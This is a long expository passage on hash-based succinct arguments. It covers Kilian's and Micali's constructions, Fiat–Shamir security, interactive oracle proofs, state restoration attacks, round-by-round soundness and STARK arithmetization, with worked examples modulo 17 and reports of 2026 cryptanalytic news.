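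If the hash function behaves like a random function, about 160 bits are enough. The security proof then needs no rewinding, because the string can be recovered from the inputs the prover hashes. No known attack exploits the gap between 160 and 309 bits, which may come entirely from the method of proof. Chiesa and colleagues left open whether their bound can be improved. In *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol*, also from 2024, four of them and Yogev showed that a significant improvement would also improve the best known analysis of Schnorr's identification protocol, which researchers have tried and failed to improve for decades.

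### Micali's step: the hash chooses the queries

Kilian's verifier has to take part in the conversation, and nobody else has reason to trust the transcript, since an outsider can't know that the verifier's coins were random. Silvio Micali removed the interaction in *CS Proofs* (1994), which appeared in a journal as *Computationally Sound Proofs* in 2000. The verifier sends only random bits, so the prover can instead compute them by hashing its own message. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had used this idea, now called the Fiat–Shamir transformation, for digital signatures in 1986.

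The prover builds the tree, hashes the claim together with the root, and uses the result as the randomness that selects the positions to open. The root and the opened positions form a single document, which anyone can check at any time by recomputing the hash, deriving the same positions and following the paths. If the prover changes a symbol to satisfy one query, the root changes, and so do the selected positions.

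The claim has to go into the hash along with the root. Otherwise a prover may be able to fix the queries first and then adjust the claim to fit them. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits reported that several implementations of other proof systems left public inputs out of the hash, and showed that this let a prover forge proofs.

Even when implemented correctly, Micali's method lets a dishonest prover test its attempts privately, which it cannot do when it has to interact with the verifier. Suppose that a false claim passes with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. A prover that started a new conversation with the verifier every second would need about 35,000 years on average to succeed, and the verifier would see all the failures. With Micali's method, the prover can make a small change to its string, compute the new root and the positions it selects, and discard the attempt if those positions would expose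 the error. This takes about 2⁴⁰ attempts on average, and the verifier sees only the successful one.

Each attempt takes little computation. The prover can prepare about a million versions of the left half of the tree and a million of the right half, each with one altered symbol. Any left half can be combined with any right half, which gives 2⁴⁰ different roots. Each attempt takes one hash to compute the root and another to select the positions. At a billion hashes per second, 2⁴⁰ attempts take about 37 minutes, plus the time to check the first few selected positions, where most attempts fail.

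A cheating prover that computes t hashes succeeds with probability roughly t times the PCP's error, plus t²/2^λ for collisions in a λ-bit hash. Designers therefore aim for a much smaller PCP error, often around 2⁻¹²⁸. If 100 queries give an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, 320 queries give 2⁻¹²⁸.

| Positions in the string | Path for one query | 100 queries (error 2⁻⁴⁰) | 320 queries (error 2⁻¹²⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
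| 2²⁰ | 640 bytes | 64 kB | 205 kB |
| 2³⁰ | 960 bytes | 96 kB | 307 kB |
| 2⁴⁰ | 1,280 bytes | 128 kB | 410 kB |

These figures leave out shared hashes. In protocols with many rounds, which interactive oracle proofs introduce, the prover can also retry each round separately.

### Is a hash function random enough?

The bound for Micali's argument holds in the random oracle model. On Zero Knowledge, Yogev describes this as a setting with a truly random function that nobody can write down but everybody can query. A dishonest prover may have unlimited computing power and is limited only in the number of its queries, so the security proof rests on no unproven assumption. A real system does need an assumption, because it replaces the random function with a real one such as SHA-256 or Keccak. Yogev's co-author Alessandro Chiesa calls this replacement a heuristic step. It relies on the conjecture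 that these functions behave essentially like a random one.

Unlike a random function, SHA-256 is a short public program. There is also a limit to what cryptographers can hope to prove about it. A theorem by Gentry and Wichs, which Chiesa and colleagues cite, rules out the usual kind of security proof for one-message succinct arguments that cover all of NP. Such a proof treats the attacker as a black box and derives security from an assumption that an efficient test could refute, such as collision resistance. Kilian's four-message protocol has a proof of this kind.

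Theorists have also built examples in which the step fails. In 1998, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi described schemes that are secure with a random function but insecure with every real one. Goldwasser and Kalai did the same for the Fiat–Shamir transformation in 2003. *On the (In)security of Kilian-Based SNARGs* (Bartusek, Bronfman and colleagues, 2019) came closer to Micali's argument. Under strong assumptions, the paper constructed a collision-resistant hash function that makes the argument insecure when used for the Merkle tree, no matter which function selects the queries. All these examples were contrived, and for years many practitioners took this as a sign that ordinary protocols were safe.

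Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov weakened that case in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025). They attacked a well-known type of argument, with versions used in practice, that checks a computation layer by layer. The argument encodes the claimed output and the computed one as polynomials, and its verifier compares the two at a random point. Polynomials for different outputs agree at very few points, so the comparison almost always exposes a false claim. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, that point is a hash of the prover's first message. They wrote a program that computes the same hash and uses it to produce an output that differs from the claimed one but whose polynomial has the same value at that point.

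The attack works for every hash function that the program can compute, so replacing SHA-256 with a stronger function that takes a similar amount of computation would not help. Knowing what a program does is not enough either, because for any program and any desired output, the attackers could construct another program that behaves identically on all inputs, together with an accepted proof that it gives the desired output.

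The attacker must supply the program, or at least tamper with it. A verifier who wrote the program and knows that it does not compute the proof system's hash is safe from this attack. That condition is harder to meet in systems that shorten proofs by proving that a verifier accepted them, because the program must then include the verifier and its hash. The paper gives no comparable attack on Micali's construction.

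One repair is to use a hash function that takes more computation than any program the system accepts. Gal Arnon and Yogev proposed a modified transformation in 2025 that is meant to block this type of attack. In 2021, Jawale, Kalai, Khurana and Zhang proved that the original transformation is sound for deterministic computations of limited depth when used with a special hash function, if a certain lattice problem is hard enough. Their result does not cover claims where the prover supplies a secret or unverified input, which the 2025 attack requires. A verifier that can interact with the prover avoids the problem by generating its own random challenges.

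### What hash-based arguments do not assume

The shortest known arguments are at most a few hundred bytes long, far shorter than a set of Merkle paths. They use pairings, operations that link groups of points on elliptic curves. Many need a setup in which someone generates public parameters from a secret random number and then destroys the number, because anyone who keeps it can prove false claims. Kilian's and Micali's arguments need no such secret, since their only parameter is a hash function that everyone may know.

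Systems built on elliptic curves also assume that the discrete logarithm problem is hard. Given a point G on a curve, it is easy to compute its multiple k·G, but recovering k from the result should be infeasible. A prover that could solve this problem could recover the secret number behind a pairing-based setup or, in curve-based systems without a setup, open a commitment in more than one way.

A large quantum computer would solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. In *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 835 error-corrected qubits are enough for a 256-bit curve, compared with 1,098 in the best earlier estimate. The leading term of their formula gives about two billion of the most demanding operations. Hash functions have no comparable known weakness. Quantum search does speed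 up offline retries, from about 2¹²⁸ attempts to about 2⁶⁴ steps at an error of 2⁻¹²⁸, but designers can compensate with more queries.

In late 2026 the assumption also came into doubt for ordinary computers. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI announced on 26 October that an internal model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Bafna and colleagues had assumed in deriving their bound on approximation. The proof assistant Lean had checked the argument. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two originators of the hypothesis, agreed to examine it with Ryan Williams, but stressed that their taking part did not certify it. Anthropic published a separate refutation within hours, as Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports. Two days later, a group in Bochum posted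 a preprint that builds on these results to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves in subexponential time. Guan and colleagues describe the refutations as "still under review" and the curve algorithm as conditional on them.

Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* gives the claimed running time for a curve over a b-bit prime field as 2^O(b/(log b)^¼). Older general methods take about 2^(b/2) steps, or 2¹²⁸ for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve. The new formula contains an unknown constant. If it were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the algorithm would take 2¹⁵² steps on P-256 and be faster than the older methods only beyond 65,536 bits. The preprint gives no concrete running time for P-256, so the formula alone is not evidence of a practical attack.

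A US National Security Agency (NSA) warning on 2 December may concern something else. The agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography and referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. An official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said only that these discoveries differ from the theoretical findings Anthropic had published that week. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected, because the agency told operators to look for them and for pairing-based cryptography but still accepts larger curves and RSA for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the same larger curves and RSA keys.

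Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, adds that a source he considers reliable told him P-256 was broken. He notes that cryptographers call a scheme "broken" if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can attack it in practice. US agencies said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", and nobody has publicly recovered a private key. The evidence for a serious weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore indirect, but strong enough to count against using them in a new proof system that has to last.

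None of this directly affects arguments that use only hashes. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis could in principle matter to them, because the search for a collision can be written as a logical formula. But for SHA-256, such a formula has tens of thousands of variables. Even an algorithm that took only 2^(n/100) steps on n variables would need 2⁵⁰⁰ steps for 50,000 variables, while a plain collision search takes about 2¹²⁸.

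Collision resistance is an unproven assumption, and AI systems are now testing related ones. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an improved attack on the cipher AES reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. AES is not a hash function, and the attack does not work on the full cipher. Writing about post-quantum encryption, Schneier argues that newer algorithms are more exposed to AI cryptanalysis because people have studied them less. The same reasoning applies to hash functions such as Poseidon, which cryptographers designed in the late 2010s to run efficiently inside proof systems and have scrutinised far less than SHA-256.

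## Interactive oracle proofs

In Kilian's and Micali's arguments, the prover commits to a PCP with a Merkle tree, but known PCPs are too long to write down in practice. An interactive oracle proof (IOP) can replace the PCP and be much shorter. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner defined the model in *Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2016). Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum independently proposed an equivalent model the same year, calling it "probabilistically checkable interactive proofs".

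An IOP has k rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a challenge and the prover replies with a proof string. The verifier may query a few positions of that string in the same round or any later one. In a public-coin IOP, the challenges are random coin tosses, and the verifier makes all its queries after receiving the last string. IOP designers try to minimize the number of rounds, the total length of the strings and the total number of queries.

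A PCP is an IOP with one round and an empty challenge. An interactive proof is an IOP whose verifier reads every reply in full. An IOP prover can adapt each new string to the challenges so far but can't change a string it has already sent. Like PCPs, IOPs can prove claims whose ordinary proofs are exponentially long, whereas interactive proofs cover only problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

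### Why rounds shorten the proof

A PCP must contain an answer to every challenge the verifier might draw, while an IOP prover answers only the challenges it receives. In the algebraic proof for an assignment of a million bits, sum-check takes 18 rounds, and each reply is a polynomial in one variable of degree at most 27. In an IOP, the prover sends 18 × 28 = 504 numbers. In a PCP, the last reply depends on the 17 earlier challenges, each of which can take 10,007 values, so the proof must contain about 10⁶⁸ versions of that reply alone.

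Proof composition has the same problem. If the outer verifier tosses r coins, a composed PCP contains 2^r inner proofs, one for each possible outcome. In *Short Interactive Oracle Proofs with Constant Query Complexity, via Composition and Sumcheck* (2016), Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues let the verifier announce its coin tosses after the prover has sent the outer proof, so the prover writes only one inner proof. With 30 coin tosses and inner proofs of 1,000 bits, the inner part shrinks from about a trillion bits to 1,000. The announcement doesn't help a dishonest prover, because it can no longer change the outer proof.

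This is enough to remove the logarithmic factors from the length of a proof that a table of N symbols is close to a Reed–Solomon codeword. A known outer proof reduces the question to many smaller tables of about √N symbols each. The inner proof for each small table is longer than the table by a factor of some power of log N. A PCP must include the inner proofs for all the small tables, so its length exceeds N by the same factor. An IOP needs only a constant number of inner proofs, and their total length is √N times a power of log N, which is less than N for large N.

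### Merging many checks into one

Interaction also lets the verifier replace many checks with a single one. For example, suppose the prover claims that some input satisfies a circuit of n NAND gates, where a gate with input bits a and b outputs c = 1 − ab. The prover sends three encoded lists giving the left input, the right input and the output of every gate. The verifier must check that the error c − 1 + ab is 0 at every gate, that all the values are bits, and that each wire carries the same value at both ends. Checking all this gate by gate would take at least n queries.

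Instead, the verifier draws a random number r and asks the prover to show that

e₀ + e₁r + e₂r² + … = 0,

where e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are the errors of the individual checks. Suppose there are four checks modulo 17 and the errors are 0, 3, 5 and 0. The sum is then 3r + 5r², which is 0 only for r = 0 and r = 13, so 15 of the 17 possible challenges expose the prover. With n checks, at most n − 1 challenges fail to do so, by the agreement bound for polynomials.

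The prover must send the lists before it learns r. If it knew in advance that r would be 13, it could choose values that produce these errors and pass. A PCP can also contain the lists, but then it needs, for each possible r, a separate proof that the sum is 0. In a field of 2⁶⁴ elements, that means 2⁶⁴ proofs, while the IOP prover writes only the one for the r it receives.

Powers of r work only if the field has more elements than there are checks, and each symbol of such a field takes about log n bits. To keep the length linear when counted in bits, Ben-Sasson and colleagues use a field of constant size. The verifier takes its multipliers from a small fixed collection of lists, built so that most of the lists give a nonzero sum whenever at least one error is nonzero. It can pick a list with O(log n) coin tosses. The merged check also avoids rearranging the circuit's wires into a regular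 network. Earlier short PCPs needed this step, which added either logarithmic factors to the length or many queries.

### How long the proofs are

For circuits, the result is a three-round IOP with a constant number of queries, a soundness error of 1/2 and a total length of O(n) bits. The closest PCP, from 2013, also has linear length, but it makes n^ε queries, and the constant in its length grows exponentially in 1/ε.

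Translating a machine computation of T steps into a circuit reintroduces a logarithmic factor, so this IOP has length proportional to T log T. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2019) removed that factor for machine computations over large fields. Their proofs have length proportional to T and need a constant number of queries, and the verifier's time grows as a power of log T. The prover performs on the order of T log T field operations.

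The constant-query results leave a constant soundness error, but a non-interactive argument needs an error of around 2⁻¹²⁸. In *Improved Round-by-round Soundness IOPs via Reed-Muller Codes*, Minzer and Zheng (2025) constructed linear-length IOPs that reach an error of 2^(−λ) with a number of queries proportional to λ, in about log log n rounds. This query bound holds for λ up to (log n)²/log log n. Ignoring constant factors, that allows λ = 128 for 2³⁰ constraints but not for 2²⁰. They suspect that linear-length IOPs can't use fewer queries, because all known IOPs rely on error-correcting codes. Codewords of linear length can agree on a constant fraction of their positions, so each query misses an error with constant probability.

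| Proof | Total length | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Two-query PCP from high-dimensional expanders | n·(log n)^C | 2 symbols |
| PCP of linear length (2013) | 2^O(1/ε)·n | n^ε |
| IOP for circuits (2016) | O(n) bits | constant |
| IOP for machine computations over large fields (2019) | O(T) | constant |
| Minzer and Zheng (2025), error 2^(−λ) | O(n) | O(λ) |

### From an IOP to a single document

Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner also showed how to turn a public-coin IOP into a succinct argument without interaction, by what is now called the BCS transformation. It uses a Merkle tree for each proof string and the Fiat–Shamir transformation for the challenges:

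1. The prover hashes the claim x to get a starting value, σ₀ = H(x).
2. In round i, it hashes x together with σᵢ₋₁ to get the challenge. It writes the proof string for that challenge and computes the string's Merkle root Rᵢ.
3. It computes σᵢ = H(Rᵢ, σᵢ₋₁), which depends on the claim and on every root so far.
4. After the last round, the hash of x and σₖ selects the positions to open.

The document consists of the k roots, the value σₖ and the opened positions with their paths. The verifier recomputes the chain from the roots, derives the same challenges, checks the paths and applies the IOP's test. The prover must fix the strings in order, because it can't compute a challenge without the roots of all earlier strings. With one round, this is essentially Micali's construction.

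Each extra round adds one root to the document, which contains k + q·(log₂ p + 2) + 1 hashes, where k is the number of rounds, q the number of queries and p the total length of the strings. For 100 queries, 2³⁰ positions and 256-bit hashes, the document is 102.5 kB with one round and 103.1 kB with 20.

Kilian's interactive protocol extends to IOPs in the same way, with the verifier sending the challenges itself. Several papers relied on this version before Chiesa and colleagues first proved it secure in 2024. Their bound is like the one for Kilian's protocol, except that the search for a collision may take up to k times as long.

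The proof requires a public-coin IOP, and some IOPs with secret coin tosses become insecure under this method. Suppose the verifier secretly reads a few positions of the first string to choose its next challenge. With a Merkle tree, it has to ask the prover to open those positions, so the prover learns the queries before it writes the second string.

### Returning to an earlier round

Micali's prover can retry in private until the hash gives it a favourable challenge, but it faces only one challenge. In a protocol with many rounds, the prover can retry until the first challenge is favourable, keep it, and then do the same in the second round. Starknet's *Explore the Full Security Analysis of STARK* explains that a low soundness error in the interactive protocol is therefore not enough to make the hashed version of an IOP secure.

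Suppose a false claim passes only if the prover is lucky in every round, and that the live soundness error is 2⁻¹²⁰. The number of attempts then depends on how the error is spread over the rounds:

| Rounds | Probability of luck in each round | Average attempts with hashed challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻¹²⁰ | about 10³⁶ |
| 3 | 2⁻⁴⁰ | about 3.3 trillion |
| 12 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 12,288 |
| 120 | 1/2 | 240 |

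A cheating prover interacting with a live verifier would need about 10³⁶ conversations to succeed in all four cases. If the challenges are instead computed with a hash function, the prover can break the 120-round protocol in a fraction of a second.

Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner call this a state restoration attack, because the prover in effect returns the verifier to an earlier state and receives fresh coin tosses. If the prover plays b rounds in total, including repeats, it succeeds with probability at most the live error times the number of ways to choose k + 1 rounds out of b. That number is about b^(k+1)/(k+1)! for large b.

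The proof of the bound turns the attacker into a prover that interacts with the real verifier. This prover guesses which k + 1 of the b rounds will make up the winning conversation, passes those to the real verifier, and simulates the verifier's coin tosses in the others. It succeeds if the attack would have succeeded and the guess is right. For some IOPs no better bound is possible. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* gives a similar estimate for ordinary interactive proofs with μ challenges, where Q hash computations can raise the error by a factor of about Q^μ.

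Designers can compensate by running several copies of the protocol in parallel and accepting only if all succeed. For the 120-round protocol, about 60 copies keep the error below 2⁻¹²⁸ against a prover that plays 2⁶⁰ rounds, but require 60 times as many queries. Many IOPs lose far less security than the general bound allows, so they need fewer copies or no repetition.

### Round-by-round soundness

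Such attacks weaken sum-check only slightly. A cheating prover needs luck in only one round, because after a lucky draw its remaining claim is true and it can answer honestly. The soundness error of the interactive protocol is therefore roughly the sum of the individual rounds' errors, not their product. In 2019, Canetti and colleagues introduced a measure that distinguishes protocols like sum-check from the one with 120 coin tosses.

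Minzer and Zheng describe round-by-round soundness by labelling every partial transcript "doomed" or "not doomed". The initial transcript is doomed exactly when the claim is false, and the verifier rejects a final transcript exactly when it is doomed. The round-by-round soundness error is the highest probability, over all rounds and all doomed partial transcripts, that the transcript stops being doomed in a single round.

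In the sum-check example modulo 17, the transcript is doomed while the prover's current claim about the remaining sum is false. The bounds for the two rounds were 2/17 and 1/17, so the round-by-round error is at most 2/17. In the protocol with 120 coin tosses, any toss that can change the label does so with probability 1/2 or 1, so the round-by-round error is at least 1/2 even though the live error is 2⁻¹²⁰.

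If the round-by-round error is ε, the live error is at most kε. A prover that computes t hashes draws at most t challenges, and each ends the doomed state with probability at most ε. Regardless of the number of rounds, its probability of success is therefore at most tε, plus about 3t²/2^λ for the chance of breaking the commitments with a λ-bit hash.

If the earlier 18-round sum-check is run over a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, ε is 27/2¹²⁸. A prover that draws 2⁶⁰ challenges can then pass the sum-check on a false claim with probability at most about 2⁻⁶³. The general bound for state restoration is far above 1 for the same protocol, so it guarantees nothing.

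*On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks* (Holmgren, 2019) showed that round-by-round soundness is equivalent to soundness against state restoration. Proving round-by-round soundness has since become standard for deployed protocols. *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs* (Block, Garreta and colleagues, 2023) proved that FRI, the proximity test used in STARKs, is secure when its challenges are generated by hashing. *A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI* (Garreta, Mohnblatt and Wagner, 2025) gave a simpler analysis.

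### Every hash-based argument contains an IOP

The BCS transformation builds an argument from an IOP and a hash function. *Barriers for Succinct Arguments in the Random Oracle Model* (Chiesa and Yogev, 2020) proves a converse, that every succinct argument in the random oracle model can be turned into an IOP.

Their construction replaces the hash function with the IOP verifier. Whenever the argument's prover would compute a hash, the IOP prover sends the input to the verifier, which replies with a random string. At the end, the prover sends the finished argument. The verifier then runs the argument's check, looking up the hashes it needs in the transcript.

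Hashes that don't depend on each other can share a round. All hashes on one level of a Merkle tree are independent, so about 32 rounds are enough for a tree with 30 levels. With a separate round for each hash, the prover in the example with 2³⁰ positions would need about two billion rounds.

A dishonest prover might also submit the same input twice and use whichever answer suits it. The verifier has to rule this out without reading billions of inputs. The prover therefore stores each round's inputs in a table, together with a perfect hash function, which assigns each input a different cell and has no cryptographic purpose here. A given input can then appear in only one cell per round, so the verifier checks that cell in every round and rejects if it finds the input more than once. To locate the cell, the verifier needs to read only a few bits of the function's description.

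The number of queries is at most proportional to the length of the argument plus v·a, where v is the number of hashes the argument's verifier computes and a is the number of successive rounds in which the honest prover computes hashes. For Micali's argument with 100 queries, v is about 3,100 and a is about 32, so v·a is about 100,000, while the tables hold billions of entries. The resulting IOP is therefore useful only if the argument is short and both v and a are small. The IOP verifier must also be allowed to send long random strings and later read only a few positions of them.

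Turning this IOP back into an argument requires it to be sound against state restoration. Chiesa and Yogev show that the IOP has this property if the original argument remains sound when a dishonest prover may redraw individual hash values. Their theorem doesn't cover arguments whose security depends on other assumptions. Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan showed in 2009 that those with the usual black-box security proofs must contain a PCP.

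Chiesa and Yogev used the converse to argue that a verifier can't work with very few hashes. If v·a were far below the number of bits of security, the resulting IOP would give an algorithm for 3SAT that contradicts the randomised exponential time hypothesis. If the refutations of this hypothesis announced in October 2026 hold up, the argument fails, but the converse still stands because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

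They give a second argument for deterministic computations that doesn't depend on it either. If such an IOP had s bits of security and a verifier that needs little memory, any computation of T steps could run in memory of order s⁴, up to logarithmic factors, even if T is much larger. Neither argument rules out a verifier that computes very few hashes when the honest prover computes its hashes in a long sequence, each depending on the one before. No known construction works this way, and whether one could is an open problem.

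## From a program to polynomial equations

The IOPs in the previous section prove claims about circuits, but people write programs. A STARK is a succinct argument that combines an IOP with a hash function and needs no secret setup. It starts from the record of a program's run, which the prover turns into tables of numbers. The rules of the computation become polynomial equations that the tables must satisfy.

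### The trace and its extension

The trace is the record of the run. *Anatomy of a STARK* describes it as a table of field elements with one row for each of T cycles and one column for each of w registers. A program that computes Fibonacci numbers needs only one column. Modulo 17, a run of four steps gives 1, 1, 2, 3, and the prover claims that the output is 3.

The prover assigns these values to the points 1, 4, 16 and 13. These are the successive powers of 4 modulo 17, and the next power is 1 again. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 takes the four values at those points:

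f(x) = 6 + 6x + 4x² + 2x³

Multiplying a point by 4 leads to the next row, and multiplying it by 16 leads to the row after that. The rule that each number is the sum of the two before it therefore becomes

f(16x) − f(4x) − f(x) = 0

This must hold at x = 1, where it becomes 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and at x = 4, where it becomes 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. It does not apply at x = 16 or x = 13, because fewer than two rows follow each of them and the powers of 4 would wrap round to the start.

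The prover then evaluates f at the other twelve nonzero numbers modulo 17. This longer table, called the low-degree extension of the column, is a Reed–Solomon codeword of rate 4/12. The prover commits to it with a Merkle tree. If x is one of the twelve points, so are 4x and 16x, so the verifier can check the rule using only entries in the table. The prover leaves out the original points because the check would divide by zero at two of them.

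### The quotient

With the coefficients of f filled in, the left side of the rule is 11 + 15x + 4x² + 4x³. A polynomial is zero at 1 and at 4 exactly when (x − 1)(x − 4) divides it without remainder. Here it does, and the quotient is 4x + 7. Checking that the rule holds in every row therefore reduces to checking that a single quotient is a polynomial of low degree.

Suppose the verifier picks x = 3. It reads the table at x, 4x and 16x, which are 3, 12 and 14 modulo 17, and finds f(3) = 12, f(12) = 13 and f(14) = 4. The left side of the rule is 4 − 13 − 12 = −21, which is 13 modulo 17. The divisor is (3 − 1)(3 − 4) = −2, which is 15 modulo 17. The quotient is 2, since 2 × 15 = 30, which is 13 modulo 17. This matches 4x + 7 at x = 3, which is 19, or 2 modulo 17.

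For a trace of a million rows, the divisor has about a million factors, and multiplying them out would take the verifier as long as running the program. This is why the points are powers of one number, which makes the product of (x − p) over all T points p equal to x^T − 1. In the example, the divisor is (x⁴ − 1)/((x − 16)(x − 13)). With 2²⁰ rows, the verifier needs 20 squarings to compute the power and a few more operations for the rows where the rule does not apply.

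### How one wrong step spreads

Suppose the prover changes the last value of the trace from 3 to 4. The polynomial through 1, 1, 2, 4 is 2 + 7x + 8x² + x³, and the left side of the rule becomes 15 + 9x + 8x² + 2x³. This is still 0 at x = 1, but it is 1 at x = 4. Dividing it by (x − 1)(x − 4) gives the quotient 2x + 1 and the remainder 6x + 11.

| x | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
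|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of 1, 1, 2, 3 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| Its quotient | 15 | 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Extension of 1, 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Its quotient | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 16 | 13 |

One altered value changed all twelve entries of the extension. But the verifier does not have the correct table to compare against, so the last row is the one that matters. An honest quotient has degree at most 1. The false one equals 2x + 1 + 6/(x − 4), and setting that equal to any polynomial a + bx gives a quadratic equation with at most two solutions. The last row therefore differs from every polynomial of degree at most 1 in at least ten of its twelve positions.

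The prover can commit to the last row as it stands, but that row is far from every low-degree polynomial, so a low-degree test will expose the prover. Or it can commit to some polynomial a + bx. The values of that polynomial match the extension at no more than two of the 12 points, so each random check catches the prover with probability at least 10/12.

The chance of catching an error is no worse for long traces. Suppose a trace has 2²⁰ rows, the column is extended to 2²³ points, and one step is wrong. If both committed tables come from polynomials of the right degree, the two sides of the equation agree on fewer than 2²⁰ points, so one check at a random point finds the error with probability above 87%. Sampling the original trace directly would almost certainly miss it.

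### A table that is right in half its positions

The argument so far assumes that the extension comes from a low-degree polynomial, but a prover can send a table that does not. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on the basic form of a STARK, and the same twelve points are enough to illustrate it.

The false claim is that four numbers can be arranged in a circle so that each is 1 more than the one before it. This is impossible because going once around the circle would add 4, which is not 0 modulo 17. The rule is f(4x) − f(x) − 1 = 0 at all four original points, so the divisor is x⁴ − 1. The prover starts at 3 and repeatedly multiplies by 4 to get the points 3, 12, 14 and 5, where it writes the values 0, 1, 0, 1. It does the same from 9 and from 10. Wherever the table holds a 0, the next value is 1, so the rule is satisfied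 and the quotient is 0. The table and its quotient therefore both agree with the polynomial 0 in the same six of the twelve positions, and a random check finds nothing wrong half the time.

More checks would still catch this prover, but a technique called DEEP makes each check more likely to do so. After the prover has committed to the table, the verifier picks a random point α outside it, from a field much larger than the table, and asks for f(α) and f(4α). The prover has to answer from one particular polynomial, or it will fail a later test for low degree. If it answers from the polynomial 0, the rule forces the quotient at α to be −1/(α⁴ − 1). But the polynomial that fits half of the quotient table gives 0 there, so the prover has contradicted itself. In general, the low-degree polynomials that a cheating prover uses for the table and its quotient satisfy the rule at very few values of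 α.

### Inputs, outputs and several rules at once

Nothing yet ties the trace to the claimed input and output, since the sequence 2, 2, 4, 6 also satisfies the Fibonacci rule. The prover must therefore also show that particular cells hold particular values. If the trace starts with 1, 1, then f(x) − 1 is zero at x = 1 and x = 4, so (x − 1)(x − 4) divides it, with quotient 2x + 14. If the output is 3, then (x − 13) divides f(x) − 3, with quotient 2x² + 13x + 5. *Winter AIR*, the documentation of an open-source STARK library, calls these conditions assertions. A prover who keeps the honest trace but claims an output of 4 satisfies the Fibonacci rule and fails the output assertion, because dividing f(x) − 4 by (x − 13) leaves a remainder of 16.

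There are now three quotients, and the verifier wants to test only one table. It sends a random r, and the prover adds the three with weights 1, r and r². For r = 5 the sum is

(4x + 7) + 5(2x + 14) + 25(2x² + 13x + 5) = 16x² + 16x + 15

The same method merges the columns of a trace with many registers. A random combination of tables is rarely close to a codeword when the tables are far from one. This is harder to prove than the corresponding fact about exact polynomials, and in their paper Ben-Sasson and colleagues study how far it holds.

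Rules may also multiply cells. A tutorial on docs.rs, a Rust documentation site, shows how to prove a computation that repeatedly replaces a number s by s³ + 42. Its rule has degree 3 in the cells, so with T rows the left side has degree up to 3(T − 1), and the prover needs a correspondingly longer extension. *Winter AIR* recommends keeping the degree of rules low, for example under 4 or 8. A designer can lower the degree by adding a column for an intermediate product, but this widens the trace.

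### A processor in equations

Somebody had to work out the equations for the Fibonacci program by hand. Doing this for every new program would be slow and would risk new mistakes each time. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) needs equations for only one computation, the working cycle of a processor. The name is a little misleading here, because a weak verifier benefits from the proof being short, whether or not it also hides the data. The cryptography writer David Wong points out that a STARK applies the same rules to every pair of neighbouring rows, which suits virtual machines because they "do the same thing over and over".

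Each row of the trace now holds the state of the processor at one step, including a clock, the values being read and written, and a program counter, which gives the address of the current instruction. The same equations apply to every row, but the instructions differ, so the trace also has selector columns. The selector s_add is 1 in rows that perform an addition and 0 elsewhere. The equation s_add·(c − a − b) = 0 therefore requires c = a + b in the addition rows and has no effect in the others. Further equations ensure that each selector is 0 or 1 and matches the instruction.

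The program itself is data in another table. Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, give a small example with three instructions. The program stores 3 at one memory address and 1 at another, then adds them and writes the result to a third. Three tables describe the run:

- The program table lists the instructions. Both sides know it in advance.
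- The processor table has one row per step. Its row rules require, for example, that the clock rises by 1 and the program counter by 4.
- The addition table holds triples (a, b, c) with the rule a + b = c.

Lookup constraints connect them. Every instruction in the processor table must occur in the program table, and when that instruction is an addition, its operands and result must occur as a triple in the addition table. Lookups also reduce to equations under a random challenge. To show that the entries 3, 5, 3 all occur in a table that contains 3 and 5, the prover states that it uses 3 twice and 5 once, and the verifier draws a random r and checks that

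1/(r − 3) + 1/(r − 5) + 1/(r − 3) = 2/(r − 3) + 1/(r − 5)

An entry missing from the table would leave a term on the left with nothing to cancel it. The prover computes the two sums in extra columns, where each row adds one term to the previous row's total, so the lookup becomes another rule about neighbouring rows. To compare whole triples, the prover first compresses each one into a single number using another random challenge from the verifier.

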